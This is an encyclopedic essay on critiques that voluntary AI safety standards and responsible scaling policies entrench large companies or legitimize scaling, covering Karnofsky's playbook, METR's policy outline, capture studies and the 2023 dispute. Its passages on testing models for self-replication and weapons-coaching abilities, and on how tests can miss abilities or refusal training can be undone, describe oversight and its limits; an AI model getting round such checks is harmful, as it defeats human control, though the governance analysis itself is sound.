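# Critiques that a standards-first AI risk strategy entrenches large companies and legitimizes scaling

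## The standards-first strategy as proposed in 2022–2023

The standards-first strategy is a plan to reduce the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) through safety standards, tests and monitoring. Companies adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and governments later write them into law. The standards apply to scaling, which means building more capable AI models, chiefly by using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. A developer may keep scaling as long as tests show that its models lack certain dangerous abilities, or as long as its safeguards can contain them. If neither condition holds, it stops scaling until its safeguards are sufficient.

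People close to the leading AI companies and to one large philanthropic funder developed the strategy in 2022 and 2023. It soon drew criticism from AI ethics scholars, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and developers who release their models for anyone to use. Their criticisms partly contradict each other. Some say the standards protect the biggest companies from competition, while others say the standards legitimize a race that should stop.

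### The Playbook

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest early case for the strategy. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Holden Karnofsky* ranks among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), he imagined a company about to build AI that could transform the world, alongside an international agency that tracks such projects and acts to shut down the dangerous ones. As a last resort, the agency would urge governments to suppress them by cyberattack or the threat of military force. No such agency existed, and standards offered a way to start without one.

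In February 2023 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take leave from 8 March to explore work on AI safety, beginning with standards. He meant documented expectations that AI companies will not build and deploy systems that pose too much risk to the world, as judged by a systematic programme of tests. Companies would enforce these expectations on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later. Open Philanthropy made him its Director of AI Strategy that July, and he did not return to running the organization.

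Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* followed in June 2023. It lists four interventions: alignment research (technical work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and information security. Karnofsky preferred "playbook" to "plan" because he thought each intervention would help a little if it went fairly well and a great deal if it went very well, even if people neglected the other three. He also disclosed that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic.

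The strategy begins with a single voluntary standard, which Karnofsky expected to be "very hacky and imperfect". His sample rule covers a model that seems able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer may not deploy such a model, or scale up significantly, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Reputable outsiders must try to break into the developer's systems and report on their security, and the developer must publicly explain why it believes the model is aligned and take comments.

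Several top companies then declare that they will follow the standard. Karnofsky allowed for motives other than conviction. The companies might want good publicity, be under pressure from staff, or expect regulation anyway and "hope to legitimize approaches to it that they can gain experience with". Once a few have signed, refusal starts to look odd, and holdouts have more trouble attracting talent and customers. His model was the campaigns for farm animal welfare, in which one company's pledge made the next company's refusal harder to defend. When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that Meta might never join, Karnofsky answered that peer pressure could work one step at a time and that regulation might come later (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*).

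Under this modest case for standards, a company could choose a lenient auditor, bend the rules, or withdraw without penalty beyond having to disclose it. Karnofsky still thought the standard would make it more painful to release a model that nobody could show to be safe, and would create a financial reward for anyone who found a way to show it. He told Wiblin that he could imagine the leading companies using such a framework for a few years, nobody else joining, and everyone having to drop it. He was not excited about that outcome, but thought the companies would still have had better incentives in the meantime.

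In the big-success case, the early adopters lead to a small industry of standard-setters, test designers and auditors. When a government decides to regulate, it hires from that industry and adopts its frameworks because, in Karnofsky's impression, governments like to copy what already works. The United States, perhaps with other countries, then enforces the standards abroad, using means that range from the threat of sanctions to cyberwarfare "or even more drastic measures". Building dangerous AI becomes difficult and risky, which slows everyone down and moves money into alignment.

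Something like the copying step came quickly. Anthropic published a policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, and in October the British government issued guidance on what it called responsible capability scaling. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues later judged Anthropic's policy against that guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. It is less clear who copied whom, since Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* praises the British government for advocating the idea.

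Karnofsky conceded that any plausible standard would be easy to game, but replied that gameable rules still change behaviour a lot. He also called it "a serious risk" that standards would slow the cautious companies and let the reckless ones overtake them. In a comment that Karnofsky printed in a footnote and found reasonable, the researcher Carl Shulman illustrated this risk with numbers. If effective computing power, meaning raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold each year, a company outside the standard with one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources reaches today's level of danger in two years, since 4 × 4 = 16. Shulman noted that campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut the use of those technologies by more than half, with lasting effect. With fourfold annual growth, halving the resources behind AI would delay progress by six months.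 Shulman thought the delay worthwhile, but mainly as time to find a better solution.

### Responsible scaling policies

The Playbook describes one standard that several companies sign, but by the time of the first company policies, companies were drafting the rules that would bind them, a change that matters for the later criticism. By the Wiblin interview in July 2023, Karnofsky had spent months on the details and found them harder than he had expected. An outside auditor needs skill with a model that its developer knows far better, and a rule against building a "bigger" model is hard to write when better algorithms, tools and prompts also make models more capable. He concluded that nobody was ready for a prescriptive standard, and that it might be best to start by asking companies to propose their own tests.

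The group he was advising, ARC Evals (now METR), was then a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It designed capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Testing whether a model would do so unprompted is a separate and harder task. ARC Evals had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself in the wild and concluded that, as far as the group could tell, it could not. The group had not yet tried fine-tuning the model, a small amount of extra training that might have changed the result.

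METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a week after Anthropic's policy, describes what such a document should contain. A responsible scaling policy states which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR asked for five parts:

- Limits: the test results that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or possibly unsafe.
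- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: a readiness to pause, and to treat dangerous models with care, if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot improve quickly.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to verify and criticise what the developer does, and a bar on rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

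The fourth part contains the conditional pause, a halt that applies only if a model reaches a limit before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first policy included such a pause, but the company dropped it in 2026. METR hoped the condition would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because both groups could expect the test results to confirm their view.

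METR also suggested an escape clause that would let a company set aside its commitments if competitors did not keep similar ones. The company would first have to exhaust other ways to reduce the danger from its rivals, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky had suggested a looser version to Wiblin, in which a company could go ahead once a rival came within a factor of ten of its dangerous system. Wiblin objected that the craziest company could then draw all the others into going ahead. "What's the alternative?" Karnofsky asked. If cautious companies must wait while others pass them, the standard slows only the cautious companies.

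### One commitment, from test to consequence

These policies are built from if-then commitments. Each is a promise that if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, then specific stronger safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, works through an example about advice on weapons.

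The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological or chemical one. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves the level of damage open, but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

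Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices carry out a chemical or biological attack, because the ideal experiment would have them build and release real weapons. Developers therefore start with a cheap test, such as a set of chemistry and biology questions. If the model does worse than a person with a search engine, it would probably be a poor substitute for an expert adviser, and the developer continues without new safeguards. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions, or may answer textbook questions well but be no help in the laboratory. The developer then needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without.

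If this evidence puts the model close to the threshold, the commitment should already take effect, because tests are imprecise and models improve between them. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, included a safety margin. It promised new tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while the real threshold was still a sixfold increase away. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before the next tests and still be below the threshold.

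The company may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, which specialists test by trying to extract it. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A company that cannot do both must not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development as soon as the warning signs appear.

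The strategy can work only as well as the tests it starts with. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability might pass with better prompts, extra training or new tools, and Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule such an ability out. He called the whole effort "experimenting and prototyping". He wrote that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulators should end up stricter than companies would be with themselves. He thought rules based on tested commitments might be possible in as little as two years or so. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defends the rough start on the grounds that AI companies release products early and improve them in use, so risk management that waits for a mature science will fall behind.

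### Entrenchment and legitimation

Critics of the strategy often treat two charges as one. The charge of entrenchment is about competition. The largest AI developers already employ safety teams, test designers and lawyers. If a compulsory testing programme cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. Karnofsky told Wiblin, as a point in favour of standards, that large drug companies have become very good at proving safety to the US Food and Drug Administration, perhaps to the point of prioritising it over innovation. A small AI developer could take the same comparison as a reason to worry that standards would favour large companies.

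The original design partly answers the entrenchment critique. The expensive safeguards apply only to models near a threshold, and METR suggested much simpler policies for developers who are not advancing the frontier. This answer is weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot keep safeguards in place after release, so a threshold that requires some extra security from a closed company might rule out an open release altogether. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem but left open whether any particular commitment made sense for open models.

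The legitimation critique is about scaling itself. On this view, the harm comes from the message that scaling is responsible as long as a company has a policy for it, and the harm would remain even if every developer, large or small, carried the same burden. The critique does not depend on bad faith, unlike the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or inadequate work as safety work in order to look responsible. A company can write a sincere policy, follow it, and still help persuade a legislature that nothing stronger is necessary. METR encountered this worry within a month. In October 2023 it edited its page after readers feared that it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one.

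Much of the disagreement over legitimation is about what would have happened without the standards. If a general halt was achievable in 2023, the standards may have done great harm by offering a respectable alternative to it. Karnofsky thought a world in which few people pushed AI forward was "off the table", because most of those doing so did not believe in the existential risk or did not care about it. If he was right, a halt was unlikely even without the standards.

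The remedies for the two critiques also conflict. Exempting small developers and open-weight models would ease the worry about entrenchment, but people who want scaling to stop would see the exemption as a loophole. A strict pause would satisfy them, but it might lock in today's market leaders.

### Two forms of the capture claim

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to favor the industry they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the theory to the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture does not require bribery and can happen through subtler channels. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists several, including lobbying, campaign finance, shared professional networks and regulators' reliance on information from industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026)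 adds the hiring of former regulators and influence over the wording of rules.

Several of these channels are part of the Playbook's big-success case. Karnofsky hoped that governments would hire from among the people who built the voluntary standards and would adopt their frameworks. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that when industry and regulators draw on the same pool of qualified people, they can fall into groupthink about what the risks are. But a government without its own experts has to recruit them from outside, and in 2023 few people anywhere knew how to test a frontier model. Critics can point to this overlap as a mechanism, but whether it did any harm depends on what the rules came to contain.

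The capture claim takes two forms, with nearly opposite predictions. In the strict-rules form, incumbents want demanding regulation because their rivals cannot afford to comply. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the result as market power that survives "under the guise of oversight". This form predicts that the largest developers will lobby for licences, compulsory audits and limits on open-weight release, and will oppose exemptions for small companies. It also predicts that smaller developers will leave the market or sell to larger ones once such rules pass.

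In the weak-rules form, incumbents want as little binding regulation as possible. They would then oppose laws with real penalties, praise voluntary commitments as sufficient, ask to write their own thresholds and grade their own tests, and loosen their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. This form is closer to the charge of legitimation, because a voluntary policy is most useful to such a company as a reason for legislators to do nothing more.

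A company can fit both descriptions if it seeks rules that burden others and exemptions for itself. Critics most readily cite public calls for regulation, but these are consistent with either form and with sincere concern. The text of the bill is better evidence because it shows whom the bill covers, what the company would have to do that it does not do already, and which stricter rules the bill would replace. A developer that backs a mild national law in order to override tougher state laws has called for regulation while acting as the weak-rules form predicts.

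## AI ethics scholars on regulatory capture and safety-washing, from 2023

On 31 March 2023, almost six months before Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell issued a short public statement. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper credited to the four AI ethics scholars, covered the harms of ever-larger language models, from bias to energy use. Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company ousted her after the paper, as Leach recounts in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

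The four were responding to a call for a pause, not a proposal for standards. That week the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited their Stochastic Parrots paper, and they objected. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion toward imaginary digital minds. According to the summary that heads *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by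 DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The summary says regulators should work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

Part of the complaint concerned who was behind the letter. Axbom (2023) reproduces a passage describing FLI as a "longtermist organization" and connecting it with hopes for "radically enhanced posthumans" and the colonization of space. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities and its narrative about AI benefited FLI's supporters. Ignoring active harms, she added, "is a privilege that some of us don't have".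 The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, signed the letter.

### From the pause letter to safety standards

In May 2023, AI company heads including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). By September, Anthropic had a policy that set thresholds for catastrophic abilities. The March objection applies better to such policies than to the pause letter, because a pause would at least have required the companies to give something up.

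Applied to standards, the argument starts from the premise that whoever defines the risk largely decides which rules follow. If the danger is a model that can coach someone through making a biological weapon, the remedy is to test for that ability and tighten security once a model has it. Most of the people who can design such a test work at AI companies or with them. Disclosure, liability and labor law are the remedies if the danger is instead a company that trains on people's work without asking, underpays the workers who label its data and sells the product to police forces. Capability evaluations don't address those harms, so a company could pass every test in Karnofsky's weapons example and still have no obligation to remedy them.

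Critics usually call this the distraction argument, but it also holds that rules about a future catastrophe leave the company's present power intact. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports both points from an AI ethics researcher. The researcher said that an outsized focus on text and image generators lets uses in law enforcement, the military and surveillance go ignored, and that when someone raises those uses, the developers reply that the problem has nothing to do with them.

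The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, applied the argument to government testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research and evaluation. AI Now's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats the agreements as proof that the companies had persuaded the government to regulate "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". The agreements don't establish this on their own, because a government that wanted to check the companies' claims would also have needed access to their models.

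Defenders of standards can reply that they and their critics ask for many of the same things. The Stochastic Parrots statement agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify and criticise what a developer does, and DAIR wanted transparency and accountability. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which has no sympathy for the companies, also lists independent audits among its remedies. A law that forces developers to open their models and records to inspectors would serve both camps.

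The overlap is real but smaller than it looks. Checking whether a model can help with a pathogen requires biologists, access to the model and perhaps secrecy about the results, while checking how a company treats its data workers requires contracts, payrolls and the right to publish. A statute that requires audits but lists only catastrophic risks will fund the first kind. Whether the ethics agenda gains from an alliance therefore depends on which risks the statute lists, which is what the four authors were already arguing about.

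### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument, as a claim about public opinion, in survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who encountered narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

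This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but much weaker evidence against the version that matters for standards, which concerns legislators, officials and the people who draft rules. Survey participants can easily worry about two things at once, but legislative committees have limited hearings and testing institutes have limited staff. The forum essay argues that extinction is the wrong message for building public pressure, but credits the same message with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures, after lobbying by a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI. If the message works differently on politicians, an experiment on the public cannot settle how it affects their agenda.

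A better test would track how a rule's text changes during drafting. Birhane and colleagues mention one such case, the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Companies took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues say each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The distraction argument predicts this outcome, but we would also expect it if the companies simply disliked obligations and cut whichever ones had the weakest defenders, in which case talk of extinction need not have played any part.

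### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

Safety-washing is one of several "washing" accusations, which AI ethics scholars knew well because an earlier one had been aimed at their own field. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe washing as promoting a positive value as the defining quality of a practice, even when the practice does harm. Researchers had already written about "fairwashing", where a company creates a false impression that its models are fair, and "privacy-washing", where it advertises a protection that its product does not give.

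Ethics-washing is the closest precedent. In 2018, amid a series of scandals and growing talk of regulation, AI companies moved the discussion toward voluntary ethical principles, responsible practices and technical fixes for bias. Yew and Judge draw here on a 2019 essay by Ochigame, who argued that companies had promoted the whole field of "ethical AI" to steer governments away from strict rules. Ochigame also wrote that technology companies most prefer rules that leave responsible practices voluntary, followed by rules that encourage or require technical adjustments without much effect on profits.

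The charge against responsible scaling policies is Ochigame's argument about "ethics" applied to "safety". The policies were voluntary, and their requirements were largely technical. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance, when it announced its policy in 2023, that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a conditional policy is supposed to impose little burden while models are below the threshold, and an honest company could have written the same sentence as a cynical one.

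Scholars have not settled on terms for safety-washing. Birhane and colleagues do not list it as a separate capture mechanism. They use "ethics washing" for any company that poses as a guardian of ethics, transparency, accountability or safety without taking meaningful action, or while undermining those principles. Researchers who study safety benchmarks use "safety-washing" more narrowly, to mean passing off general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

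The ethics field's own experience with corporate funding makes the charge somewhat more credible, but also awkward. Birhane and colleagues point out that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm, including the one where they presented their paper, and that many organizers and participants draw salaries from those companies. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a group at that conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had. If company money were enough to discredit a body of work, it would discredit ethics research as well as safety research.

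Yew and Judge prefer to speak of "framing" because they don't accuse companies of washing or pretext. To prove washing, a critic has to show that a company exaggerated or hid what a practice really does, and to prove a pretext, that the company had another motive. Yew and Judge allow that a safety technique may well protect people, and they study how it also influences the law.

They describe a loop in which companies present capability evaluations as a rigorous science, so governments can rely on the companies' if-then commitments, but also as a "nascent" one, so governments should not write detailed rules yet. The sensible policy is then to fund more research on evaluations, which makes evaluations look more rigorous and so strengthens the case for relying on the commitments. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was a nascent field in which officials should invest.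 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote during the 2024 debate over a California safety bill that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge call this backburning, after the firefighting practice of lighting a small controlled fire so that a larger one has nothing left to burn. Government testing institutes are also part of the loop. Britain's institute often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them, so its existence may reassure the public without giving it any information.

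This argument supports the weak-rules form of the capture claim, and it is the best statement of the legitimation critique in the ethics literature. It has two weaknesses. Yew and Judge chose their examples to illustrate a mechanism and did not count cases for and against it. The science of evaluations also really was immature, as Karnofsky had concluded in 2023 with no product of his own to protect (though he was married to Anthropic's president). A company could truthfully object to rules on those grounds and still find the objection convenient. How companies behave as the tests improve would show their motive. A company that objected only to premature rules should object less each year, whereas one that was backburning will find a new reason to object.

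Yew and Judge also list open-source release as an anti-regulatory technique. Google asked European legislators to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California for exceptions throughout its bill. In their account, large companies lobbied for the same exemption for open models that is usually proposed as a remedy for entrenchment.

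### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to learn which of these stories people close to the policy process believe. Most were with Americans: congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. The others were with three people from European civil society and one from Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy, said which mattered most in AI, and could add any that were missing. Interviewees named six channels most often.

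| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape research through money and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold or select what outsiders learn about models |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from deference to executives and engineers |
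| Media capture | 7 | Pay for content, co-host events, cultivate journalists |

Voluntary safety policies came up under agenda-setting, the top channel. Wei and colleagues name Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. A think-tank executive said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where arguing with them is like arguing with the military about its own statistics, and thought that anyone who accepted those terms would lose. Some interviewees also mentioned industry funding for technical staff in Congress, which Politico had reported on. In a footnote, Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation is often beneficial.

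The interviewees differed from most of the public debate on what capture would lead to. The majority feared weak rules or none. Their examples included weak requirements written into binding law, exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses using a model instead of the one that built it, and a return to self-regulation. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had no reason to want a regulatory moat because their products were not yet a commercial success, though that argument would no longer apply once the products became profitable. The other, an economist, thought the idea of a regulatory moat made no sense once a single training run costs a billion dollars, because that price is already a barrier to competitors.

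The strict-rules form got some support. The former congressional staffer thought a large company might want to turn its existing practices into law, so that it would have no new costs while its competitors had to catch up. This is a more plausible route to entrenchment than a conspiracy to write harsh rules, and it resembles Karnofsky's hope that governments would adopt standards that companies already followed.

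The study shows what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, before any major jurisdiction was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most did not think industry had captured US policy, but they thought it had a great deal of influence and might capture it. Seventeen interviews with people chosen for their expertise and availability cannot measure how much capture exists, and showing people a table of channels makes them likely to find several important.

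Metcalf (2025) offers academic support for the strict-rules form in *AI safety and regulatory capture*. The paper defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves" and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it, with smaller developers among those who would suffer. Metcalf complains, with some justification, that few authors had examined the problem in detail. Metcalf warns about what captured safety rules would do but does not measure whether companies are seeking them.

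The historical record on that point supports Metcalf less than one might expect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, and its case would be stronger if technology companies often lobbied for barriers to competition. But it concedes that in recent decades they have been remarkably unlikely to do so, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, still argues that regulation entrenches large companies, on the theory that a few companies gain so much from a badly designed rule, and each member of the public loses so little, that only the companies try to shape it. It would leave AI to the courts and to general laws on fraud, injury and contract.

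Opponents of new regulation thus tend to use "capture" for rules that are too strict, while AI ethics scholars tend to use it for rules that are too weak. The two groups can quote each other's warnings about "Big Tech" without noticing that they want opposite things. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes further than either group and argues for an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy, with redistribution and democratic control of the infrastructure. On this view, rewording a safety standard would not be enough, because almost any rule that leaves the companies in private hands would accommodate the interests that policy ought to confront.

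### Hearings, comments and newspapers

Three studies from 2026 examine documents rather than opinions. Leach analyzed the six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. They covered general principles for regulation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach chose early hearings because choices about a technology are easiest to change before people have invested in it and grown used to it. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach traces how they built a shared story about what AI is and does, and used it to argue for some forms of governance while making others look infeasible or even anti-American.

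This is evidence of access and agenda-setting, which supports what Wei's interviewees said. It does not favor one form of the capture claim over the other, because a witness with the committee's attention can ask for a licensing regime or for no law at all. Leach also came to the transcripts firmly believing that "AI" is partly a marketing term and that society need not choose to build very large general-purpose models. Some of the testimony that Leach reads as hype would read as a warning to someone who believes these models are dangerous because they are capable.

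Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the written comments that anyone may send when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. One theory of capture predicts that companies will use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only companies can produce. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 such proceedings on AI at ten agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, unreadable attachments and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source the comments cited and to help classify the sources, and checked samples by hand.

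Contrary to the prediction, businesses offered less evidence overall than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is consistent with Wei's 17 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload, with comments to a federal standards agency as the example.

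This does not rule out undue business influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If businesses supply less evidence and still get more of what they want, their influence must come from something other than the evidence, possibly private meetings and lobbying, which comment files don't record. Citations are also a poor measure of a comment's influence, because agencies often cite a comment in order to reject it on the record. Another study they review examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

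The largest catalogue of alleged capture comes from Birhane and colleagues. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and built a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and revolving doors to retaliation against whistleblowers. They then applied the list to 100 news articles, 25 from the group's own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage in the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

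The arguments that companies and officials used in these articles strongly suggest the weak-rules form of capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to national interest and competitiveness came next. Nobody who wanted strict rules in order to hold back smaller rivals would make these arguments in public.

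The count of 249 deserves more caution than the direction of the arguments. Two annotators labeled each article separately. Before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the group had collected and in 3% of the Reuters sample. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking or misreading existing law, so a copyright or privacy dispute can count as an instance even if no regulator gave way. Birhane and colleagues say they make no causal claim and did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their advice that policymakers treat the matter as an emergency needs support beyond these numbers.

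### Capture or agreement

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through an identifiable channel. Most of this literature does not meet that definition. Whether an outcome goes against the public interest is difficult to judge, as the interviewees' answers show. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them shared.

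Accusations against the standards-first strategy usually fail to meet the second condition. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured it. In an old story economists tell, Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it is good for business. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is fair within limits, but the bootleggers' support is not evidence that the ban is either a good or a bad law.

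People on the safety side were slow to take up the problem of regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he did not think advocates of regulation against extinction risk had thought very much about how capture might defeat their purpose. He had seen little writing on it, and it seldom came up in conversation unless he raised it. These advocates have reason to care, because a captured safety rule would either do nothing to prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely, regardless of its effects on competition or present harms.

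To show capture, how a law changed between drafts matters more than who approves of the result, and critics would need different evidence from most of what they have collected. Suppose a draft law requires an outside evaluator, a company asks to choose the evaluator, and the next draft allows it, although no independent expert had asked for the change. It would be hard to explain that change as agreement between the company and independent experts. But if biologists with no stake in any company had been asking for a bioweapons threshold before the companies endorsed one, the companies' support would be very weak evidence of capture.

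Wei and colleagues come nearest to this kind of evidence with a case that two interviewees raised independently. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After joining the French AI startup Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from requirements. The case involves a change of position, a financial interest and an identifiable clause. Mistral was also a challenger rather than an incumbent, and it wanted a weaker law.

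## The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

In the autumn of 2023, a group of critics who thought AI might well kill everyone attacked the standards-first strategy because they considered responsible scaling policies (RSPs) far too weak for a danger of that size. Their objection was nearly the opposite of the one raised by AI ethics scholars, who doubted that extinction was the right danger to write rules about. Most defenders of the policies also feared extinction from AI. The two sides argued under each other's posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of them had been colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, had earlier spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. MIRI became one of the policy's harshest critics.

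Britain was about to host an AI Safety Summit at the start of November, and its government had asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". Governments were already deciding whether to build on this framework, which companies had only just invented.

### No stated level of acceptable risk

Simeon Campos had spent about ten months on AI standards committees and several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. In October he compared METR's outline of an RSP with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. An organization that follows the standard first decides how much risk it will accept, based on how likely and how severe a harm could be. It then searches methodically for whatever could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes its plans until the estimates fall below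 the limit. Afterward it keeps checking the risks and reports to the people who would be harmed if it were wrong. Answering "we don't know" counts as a failure because the organization has to show that the risk is low.

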